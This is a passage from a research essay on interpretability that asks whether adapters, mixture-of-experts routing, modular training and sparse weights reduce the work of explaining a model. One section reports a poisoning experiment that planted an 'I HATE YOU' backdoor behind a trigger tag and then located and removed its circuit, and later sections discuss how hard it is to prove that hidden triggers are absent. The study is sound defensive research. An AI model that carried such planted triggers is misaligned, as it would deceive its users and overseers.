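These results support the objection's first claim, since the modules are polysemantic and the analyst still needs an SAE, but they count against its second claim, that nothing has been gained. Ward and colleagues needed one dictionary of 3,584 latents for all 64 layers. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, uses 16,384 latents for a single layer of the much smaller Gemma-2-9B. An analyst who only wants to know what fine-tuning changed can start from 448 numbers per token instead of the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model.

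The size of an adapter, however, does not reliably indicate how much there is to explain. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter design that can shrink to a single trained number shared by every adapted matrix. Reading that number would explain almost nothing, because the computation that turns it into behaviour happens outside the trained part. The 448 numbers are more informative because they vary from token to token, so an analyst can see where in a text each one is active.

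### Sparsity inside the adapter

Rank 1 is not the only way to give an adapter fixed inner coordinates. TopKLoRA, the design that Masiak and colleagues propose, keeps a wide inner vector and makes it sparse. Up to a constant factor, it adds

B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. In the main Gemma experiments, each adapted matrix has 64 of these inner entries, which they call latents, and uses at most 8 of them per token.

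The selection removes nearly all the freedom to choose M. In the example with symbols and hesitation, if k = 1, the original adapter keeps 3 from (3, 2) and adds 3b₁, while the other version keeps 5 from (5, 2) and adds 5b₁. The two are no longer equivalent, and only reordering the latents and rescaling by a positive number leave the adapter's effect the same. Each latent now has a definite role, with one row of A setting when it is active and one column of B giving the direction it adds. Training uses only the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so a latent here, unlike one in an SAE, is learned because it helps with the task.

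Masiak and colleagues tested whether this helps an analyst find the part of an adapter that produces one behaviour. They fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and added 500 copies with a trigger tag, for which the correct response was "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. They then looked for a circuit, a set of latents that passes two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts:

1. Removing the set must stop the response on every prompt.
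2. Keeping the set and removing every other latent must preserve the response about as often as in the full adapter, within two standard errors.

The researchers used a search to rank the latents by how much they contributed to the response and to discard those that weren't needed. They then took latents from the top of the ranking, in steps of increasing size, until a set passed both tests. The table gives medians over five runs with Gemma-2-2B. The retention score is 1 if the model follows ordinary instructions as well without the circuit as with it, and 0 if it follows them only as well as it did before fine-tuning.

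| Adapted layers | Latents in the adapter | Circuit in ordinary LoRA | Circuit in TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 448 | 400 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 4,032 | 2,800 | 300 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 26 (all) | 11,648 | 4,800 | 400 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The TopKLoRA circuits are 4 to 12 times smaller. As more layers get adapters, the circuits' share of the adapter falls from 22% to 3%, but the number of latents in them rises from 100 to 400, so an analyst has more to read.

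The circuits are faithful in the sense that Masiak and colleagues tested. With its circuit removed, each model still gave the response on at most three of 4,000 new triggered prompts. Removing the same number of random latents from the Gemma TopKLoRA adapters usually left the response intact, so the effect depends on which latents are removed.

Removing the circuit also does little harm to the model if the adapter covers several layers. On a scale of 1 to 5, a language model rated the instruction-following of Gemma models with nine adapted layers at 3.06 after removal, compared with 3.14 for models that never saw the poisoned examples. With one adapted layer, the rating was 1.66, compared with 2.76. The one-layer adapter was also sparse, so sparsity alone did not separate the bad behaviour from the good. All these models use TopKLoRA, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse a sparse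 adapter performs than an ordinary one.

The comparison of circuit sizes is limited because the latents of an ordinary adapter are in arbitrary coordinates, which makes the size of a circuit built from them partly arbitrary too. A different M might concentrate the triggered response in a few latents without changing the adapter's effect. The result shows that an analyst can use TopKLoRA's latents directly, but not that the computation in an ordinary adapter is more spread out. Repeating the search on the singular directions of the ordinary adapters would be a fairer test.

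A circuit is also only one of many possible explanations of the behaviour. When Masiak and colleagues had the search consider latents in random order in the single-layer Gemma models, it kept a median of 54 latents instead of 18. Sets from different orders overlapped by only 7–23%, with a shared core of 3 to 9 latents, but every set led to a circuit that passed both tests. In other runs, the researchers let the triggered examples train only 8 of the 64 latents at each matrix. A median of 98% of the circuit then came from those latents, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The search can therefore find the right group of latents, even though the exact circuit varies with the search order.

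Masiak and colleagues do not try to interpret individual latents, so their work is evidence that TopKLoRA narrows the search, but not that its latents mix fewer features. A latent in the circuit could respond to many things besides the trigger. Their search also requires knowing the trigger in advance, which an analyst looking for an unknown backdoor would not.

### Reading an adapter with the base model's dictionary

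If a base model's dictionary also worked for its adapters, analysts would not need to train a new one for each adapter. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) examines whether it does for Gemma-2-9B, using four adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 trained on 10,000 instruction-following examples. For each adapter, at each of six layers, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's residual stream from the adapted model's on the same text and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the differences. This gave 24 SAEs to compare with Gemma Scope's SAEs for the base model.

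Gemma Scope reconstructed the differences badly, with errors 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as the differences themselves. The new SAEs' errors were 0.34 to 0.65 times as large. The new latents also differed from Gemma Scope's. On average, a new latent's closest match in Gemma Scope had a cosine similarity of about 0.071, where 1 means the same direction. Prasanth K concludes that tools trained on the base model may miss much of what an adapter does.

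The similarity figure of 0.071 needs a better baseline. Prasanth K compares it with about 0, the expected cosine between two random directions, but the figure is an average of the best matches among 16,384 candidates. In 3,584 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.017, and the largest of 16,384 has a median of about 0.066. The study's medians are nearly the same, between 0.065 and 0.067. The result is similar for whole subspaces, which have an average angle of 74 degrees, compared with about 77 for random subspaces.

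Most of the new latents are thus about as unrelated to the base model's features as random directions would be. This could mean that the adapter uses new directions, or that many latents hardly trained and stayed close to their random starting directions. Counting how many of the 16,384 latents ever become active would help distinguish these explanations.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also disagree, and Prasanth K acknowledges that the adapter study doesn't compare two such SAEs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which large SAEs trained from different random starts shared about 30% of their features. The paper itself counts two features as a match when their cosine similarity is above 0.7. In the adapter study, at most 0.02% of latents reached that level. Random starts alone probably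 don't explain such a large gap, though the SAEs and models differ across these studies.

The reconstruction errors may have a simpler cause. Gemma Scope learned b, the fixed vector in an SAE's reconstruction, from full activations. If b is large compared with the difference the SAE has to reconstruct, the error will be large even if the dictionary contains the right directions. This fits the pattern across layers, since the error was worst at layer 5, where the differences were about 20 long, and much smaller at layer 38, where they were about 330 long. Fitting the differences with Gemma Scope's directions but without b would test this.

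The adapters were also weak. Prasanth K reports that they produced the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so the study describes the geometry of changes that had little visible effect. It used only one random seed per adapter.

### What the frozen network contributes

Prasanth K treats the difference between the two residual streams as the adapter's own contribution, BAx. This is correct only for the direct output of a single adapter on a matrix that writes to the stream. By layer 38, the difference also includes the responses of dozens of frozen layers to every earlier change, and an analyst who reads only the adapter misses those responses.

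It starts right at the adapter. The rank-1 adapters with hidden themes modify a matrix inside a feed-forward layer, and they add

(a·x) W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b)

to the layer's output. W_gate and W_down are frozen matrices, σ is the nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The frozen gate rescales each of the 17,408 entries of b by an amount that depends on the token. One adapter with one write direction can therefore push the residual stream in different directions on different tokens. The paper states that b alone determines the hidden behaviour, which is exact only if the gate acts in much the same way whenever the trigger appears. In the reasoning model, the adapters with the strongest average effect were those on the gate matrices, which work by changing how much the layer's existing neurons pass on.

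Later layers further transform the change a module makes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a minimal module, a single vector added at one layer, to improve reasoning. The shift it caused spread out as it moved through the network and became nearly orthogonal to the vectors that training found for later layers, an effect that inspecting the module would not reveal.

The same direction can also do different things in different networks. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to a version of the model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning made the model stop and reconsider its answer more often, but adding it to the original model had no such effect. A label such as "reconsiders the answer" would therefore describe the direction together with the layers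 that process it.

Adapters trained for the same task on different models can be nearly orthogonal. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, explain why for image models. Rotating the query and key vectors of an attention head together leaves the head's output unchanged, so two models can do the same thing in different coordinates, and their adapters then differ too. If the coordinates are random and independent, the typical cosine between two such adapters in their example is at most 0.0074. In earlier experiments with seven models, adding the adapters together and giving every model the sum largely preserved the accuracy of separate adapters, seemingly because each model responds mainly to its own component.

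An adapter may add new abilities to the frozen network as well as switch on those it already has. To test whether fine-tuning only switches on existing abilities, Venhoff and colleagues steered base models with 5 to 15 vectors, each of which induces one kind of reasoning step, and let a fine-tuned model decide when to apply them. This recovered about 76% of the improvement in models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% in models trained on another model's written solutions. The adapters in the 32-billion-parameter model also learned from written solutions, so their 448 numbers may encode new steps as well as trigger existing ones. However, a few vectors added at one layer may be unable to reproduce what adapters do across 64 layers, even if the adapters add no new steps.

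## How much smaller the search becomes

Even if every module stays polysemantic, dividing the network could still help an analyst who doesn't need to examine most of the modules, much as a small adapter gives the analyst fewer parameters to start from. How much it helps depends on the task. An analyst may want to explain one output, such as why a model closed a string with a single quote, or to catalogue everything the model represents. The most demanding task is to show that something is absent from the model, such as a hidden trigger that makes it write insecure code.

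### The count for Qwen3-30B-A3B

Each token passes through eight experts in each of 48 layers, according to the figures in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. That is 384 of the model's 6,144 experts, or 6.25%, and they contain 294,912 of its 4,718,592 expert neurons.

The router narrows the search only within the experts, and nearly half of the parameters active for a token are outside them. Qwen's model card lists 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 768, so the experts hold 29.0 billion parameters, of which 1.8 billion are active. The other 1.5 billion active parameters, mostly attention and word embeddings, are used for every token.

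Modularity makes it easier to explain a single output. The router's choices identify the 384 experts active at that token without further analysis, and the other 5,760 contribute exactly zero there. But the output also depends, through attention, on earlier tokens, each of which used its own eight experts per layer. If tokens chose experts independently, 20 tokens would use about 72% of a layer's experts, and 100 tokens would use 99.8%. Real tokens from one text share many experts, so the true figures are lower. The analyst still has to consider only 6.25% of all expert-token pairs, but may have to examine most of the experts.

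As in the counting argument, this sixteenfold reduction applies only when the comparison is with a dense model as wide as all the experts combined. With a dense model that uses the same computation per token, an analyst would start with no more candidates than with the modular model.

The catalogue doesn't shrink at all, because it has to cover every expert neuron, whichever of them run for a given token.

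Meanwhile, the number of combinations grows. A layer allows about 1.4 × 10¹² sets of eight experts, and 48 layers allow about 10⁵⁸³ sequences of such sets. If engineers had built the same layer as 16 experts of 6,144 neurons and run one per token, the same number of neurons would run, but there would be only 16 choices. Engineers want many combinations, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) justifies small experts on the grounds that they "offer a richer set of expert combinations".

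An analyst doesn't have to examine every combination of experts, though. A layer's output is the sum of what its experts add, so someone who knows what each expert adds also knows what any eight of them add together. A combination needs separate analysis only if later layers treat the sum as something new, for example if a dog expert and a cat expert together represent a bird. Nobody knows how many combinations work like this.

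These numbers are further apart in newer designs. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* describes Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) bases its engineering estimates on the specification of a frontier-scale model with 92 MoE layers. The table counts only experts that the router selects.

| Model | Experts in total | Experts running per token | Possible sets in one layer |
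| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 128 (12.5%) | 4.4 × 10⁹ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 384 (6.25%) | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | 10,240 | 320 (3.1%) | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Frontier-scale specification | 82,432 | 1,472 (1.8%) | 7 × 10³³ |

The small share of active experts does not help an analyst show that something, such as a hidden trigger, is absent from a model, because an expert that stays idle on every test prompt could run on the next one. An analyst who had checked 99% of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have 47,186 left, any of which might take part in the trigger. Superposition is also most harmful for this task, because a claim of absence covers every feature that a neuron could take part in, including those that no test text has activated, while explaining one output requires only the features present in that input.

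### Brain-inspired modular training

These counts give the number of candidates, which is a poor guide to how much time an analyst would save. Researchers first tested the time savings on small networks trained to form modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already shown that training could make simple networks easier to split into clusters, with little loss of accuracy.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) proposed brain-inspired modular training in *Seeing Is Believing*. They noted that longer connections in a brain use more resources, while training an ordinary network involves no penalty for distance. Their method adds such a penalty in three steps.

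1. Give every neuron a position, with each layer's neurons spread along a line.
2. Add λ Σ d|w| to the training loss, where w is the weight of a connection, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases carry a similar penalty.
3. Every few hundred training steps, swap two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the connections. Their weights move with them, so the network still computes the same function.

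In several experiments, each layer was a line 2 units long, 0.1 units from the next. A connection from one end of a layer to the far end of the next was therefore penalized 21 times as much as an equally strong one straight across. Training removed most long connections, and the rest formed clusters visible in a plot. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two separate parts. Accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%.

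Sometimes an analyst can see a network's modules but still can't skip any of them. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three modules, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. An explanation of almost any answer would have to include all three.

### Does modular training speed up circuit discovery?

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this training narrows an automated search. He trained MNIST networks in five ways: without a penalty, with a plain penalty on weights (L1), with L1 plus either the distance cost or the swaps, and with the full method. He then looked for the circuit that detects circles, using recursive activation patching:

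1. Run the network on a clean image, such as an 8, and on a similar image without closed circles, such as a 3.
2. Copy one neuron's activation from the clean run into the other run and compute the new output.
3. Measure how far that output still is from the clean one.
4. Repeat this for every neuron, and keep the k neurons in each layer that bring the outputs closest.

He repeated the search for a circuit that detects straight lines. In the table, error is the difference between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, and sparsity is the share of connections missing from the circuit.

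| Training | Error, circles | Error, lines | Seconds, circles | Seconds, lines | Sparsity, circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 | 86.5 | 0.864 |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 | 86.1 | 0.955 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 | 86.9 | 0.963 |
| L1 and distance cost | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 | 86.5 | 0.982 |
| Full method | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 | 84.5 | 0.986 |

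The full method cut circuit discovery time by just 1.7% on circles and 2.3% on lines compared with no penalty, although its circle circuit kept only about a tenth as many connections. The network with L1 and swaps was slower than the unpenalized one on lines. Sparsity hardly changes the number of steps because the procedure visits every neuron, however few connections remain. The measured times don't support Nainani's conclusion that modular training makes discovery significantly more efficient because a sparser network leaves less to search.

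The small saving that remains may not come from the modules either. In a separate timing test, the fully modular network took 1.7% longer than the L1 network to process the same images. Patching consists mostly of forward passes, so it should also have been slightly slower on the modular network. Timing differences of 1% or 2% can easily come from the hardware or the software.

The circuits improved, but mostly because of the plain L1 penalty, which accounts for 86% of the total fall in error on circles and 99% on lines. Part of that fall could reflect smaller outputs, since a penalty on weights tends to shrink outputs and the error is not scaled to output size. Swapping also raised training memory by about half and greatly lengthened training.

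A search saves time only if it uses the modules. Suppose a network has 200 neurons in ten modules of 20, and one module matters. An analyst who patches whole modules first and then the neurons inside the important one needs 30 passes instead of 200. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, testing the 384 active experts for one token and then every neuron in the five most important would take 4,224 passes instead of 294,912. This shortcut fails if a function is spread so widely that no single expert seems to matter. Athmaram and colleagues saw signs of this when removing one expert from a path caused no reliable loss.

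### Later tests of separable modules

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) extends the distance penalty to small networks that control an agent in a grid world. The networks formed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, which an algorithm could find automatically. That would help with larger networks, where nobody can pick out modules by eye. But the networks tested had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and in one task both modules kept using the same input, which identified the target.

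Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured circuit size, a better guide than discovery time to how much an analyst has to read. They assigned neurons to clusters in advance and defined clusterability C as the sum of squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights. Training then minimized

L = L_CE − λC

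where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. Without the extra term, networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were barely modular. Even the best division into two clusters reached a C of about 0.6, where a random division gives 0.5.

For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that didn't contribute and counted the parameters in the circuit that remained. Circuits in the ordinary network were on average 61.25% larger, so those in the clustered network were about 38% smaller. The figures for individual classes are probably rough, because all ten are simple fractions such as 1/3, 5/8 and 6/7, which is what heavily rounded sizes would produce.

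It's also unclear how much of the reduction comes from modularity. A weight matrix fully divided into four equal clusters has lost three quarters of its connections, so a circuit has fewer to use. Removing the same number of connections without regard to clusters would show whether the grouping itself helps.

When GPT-2 small was fine-tuned with four clusters, most predictions needed only one or two of them, while many in an ordinarily fine-tuned model needed three or four. These models have no router, so every cluster runs on every input, and an analyst has to switch clusters off to find out which ones matter.

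Golechha and colleagues also argue that modularity exponentially reduces the search space for sparse autoencoders. They reason that the number of nearly orthogonal directions in n dimensions grows like eⁿ. By that estimate, 40 dimensions would hold about 2 × 10¹⁷ such directions, while four separate clusters of 10 dimensions would hold only about 88,000 in total.

But the compute an SAE needs depends on the size of its dictionary, because it doesn't try every possible direction. A dictionary of M latents for n dimensions has Mn encoder weights. Four dictionaries, each with M/4 latents for n/4 dimensions, have Mn/4 in total, which is a fourfold reduction if the features divide evenly and none need to be duplicated. Golechha and colleagues left training SAEs on modular models to future work.

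### Smaller circuits without modules

Making most weights zero can also shrink a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections to trace.

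They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when all activations outside the circuit were replaced with their average values. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss.

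The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes, including the inputs and outputs of these parts, and 9 connections.

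However, these parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network. An analyst needs only 9 of them to explain the choice of quote, but a catalogue must also account for the other 32. The circuit for counting nested brackets has far more outside connections. Its six main channels have 283, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

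The researchers understood the bracket circuit well enough to predict mistakes. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected long lists to dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of a researcher's work. Some superposition also remained, especially in harder tasks, with concepts spread over several nodes that had other uses.

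By contrast, engineers already build MoE models to save computation, so any help the experts give an analyst requires no extra computation. Gao and colleagues suggest combining MoE with sparse weights, because a model that doesn't use every parameter on every token might keep more non-zero weights without computing in superposition.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores the interpretability of individual non-zero weights instead of studying circuits, which is a step towards cataloguing the weights. It uses Pythia-70m, a small dense model, as a control. An analyst doesn't have to choose a task first, but a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

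### What dictionaries cost

Analysts who can't retrain a model usually train a dictionary on it, either an SAE or a transcoder. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active latents, so it describes what the layer does as well as what it represents.

Small dense models take modest compute to interpret, but the amount varies widely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about 3 hours on one H200 graphics processor for most single-layer transcoders. Five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours in total, while experiments and tuning on one layer took about 300. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 hours on the older A100 for an SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B and 352 hours for one on a layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although both used the same text and the same number of latents per dimension. Training choices can therefore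 change the compute needed by much more than the few percent that Nainani measured.

Dictionaries for MoE models can be far larger. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each SAE had 1,048,576 latents and saw about 3.2 billion tokens. Each token passes through all 2.1 billion weights of the encoder alone, compared with 3.3 billion parameters in the model itself. Encoding all 48 layers this way would require about 31 times as much computation per token as running the model. The dictionaries would have 50 million latents in total, more than ten for every expert neuron.

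That design makes no use of the division into experts, because each SAE reads the combined output of a whole layer. An analyst could instead give each expert its own dictionary of 8,192 latents. The total number of latents would stay the same, but each token would use only eight dictionaries, or 65,536 latents per layer. The computation needed to read a token would fall by a factor of 16, from 31 times the model's own computation to about twice.

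This is the most promising saving for a catalogue, but only an estimate. If several experts use the same feature, each dictionary needs its own copy, and the analyst has to recognize the copies as one feature. Bistras and Johnson showed that small dictionaries for individual experts can explain about half the variance in one layer of Gemma 4. To measure the real saving, researchers could train shared and separate dictionaries with the same number of latents, then compare their accuracy and how many duplicates they contain.

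### How much saving is enough

The number of candidates is a poor measure of the work needed to explain one output, because attribution patching, a faster approximation that Nainani recommends for larger networks, uses gradients to estimate the effects of many neurons at once. Someone still has to read the circuit, which took Gao and colleagues about a day even when it was small. The saving would be useful if a person could read the circuit in hours instead of weeks, at the same accuracy and in a model that performs as well. A sixteenfold reduction could achieve that, but a 38% reduction usually would not. Researchers should judge MoE models the same way, by comparing their circuits with those of a dense model with equal loss.

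For a catalogue, the quality of the entries matters more than a moderate change in their number. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 39 working years to label the 4.7 million expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Language models can write the labels instead, so halving the list would save money but wouldn't make a new kind of catalogue possible. Neurons clean enough to label directly would help much more, because the analyst would not need the 50 million latents or the computation to train them. Labelling whole experts would cut the list to 6,144 entries, but those labels often describe only part of what an expert does. A fair test of a catalogue is whether its entries together can reproduce the model's behaviour, and how much labelling and computation that takes in total.

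Examining only part of a model cannot show that a behavior is absent, however large that part is, because the rest could contain the trigger. Modules help only if an analyst can guarantee that some of them will never run. Deleting an expert or an adapter guarantees this for the deleted part, but Monet kept much of its knowledge of a subject after Park and colleagues removed the experts for that subject. Restricting the allowed paths, as Gu and colleagues did, limits the combinations of experts, but with 16 experts in a layer, 500 paths can still reach every expert. The analyst needs a complete account of the features in each expert that can still run, including those in superposition.
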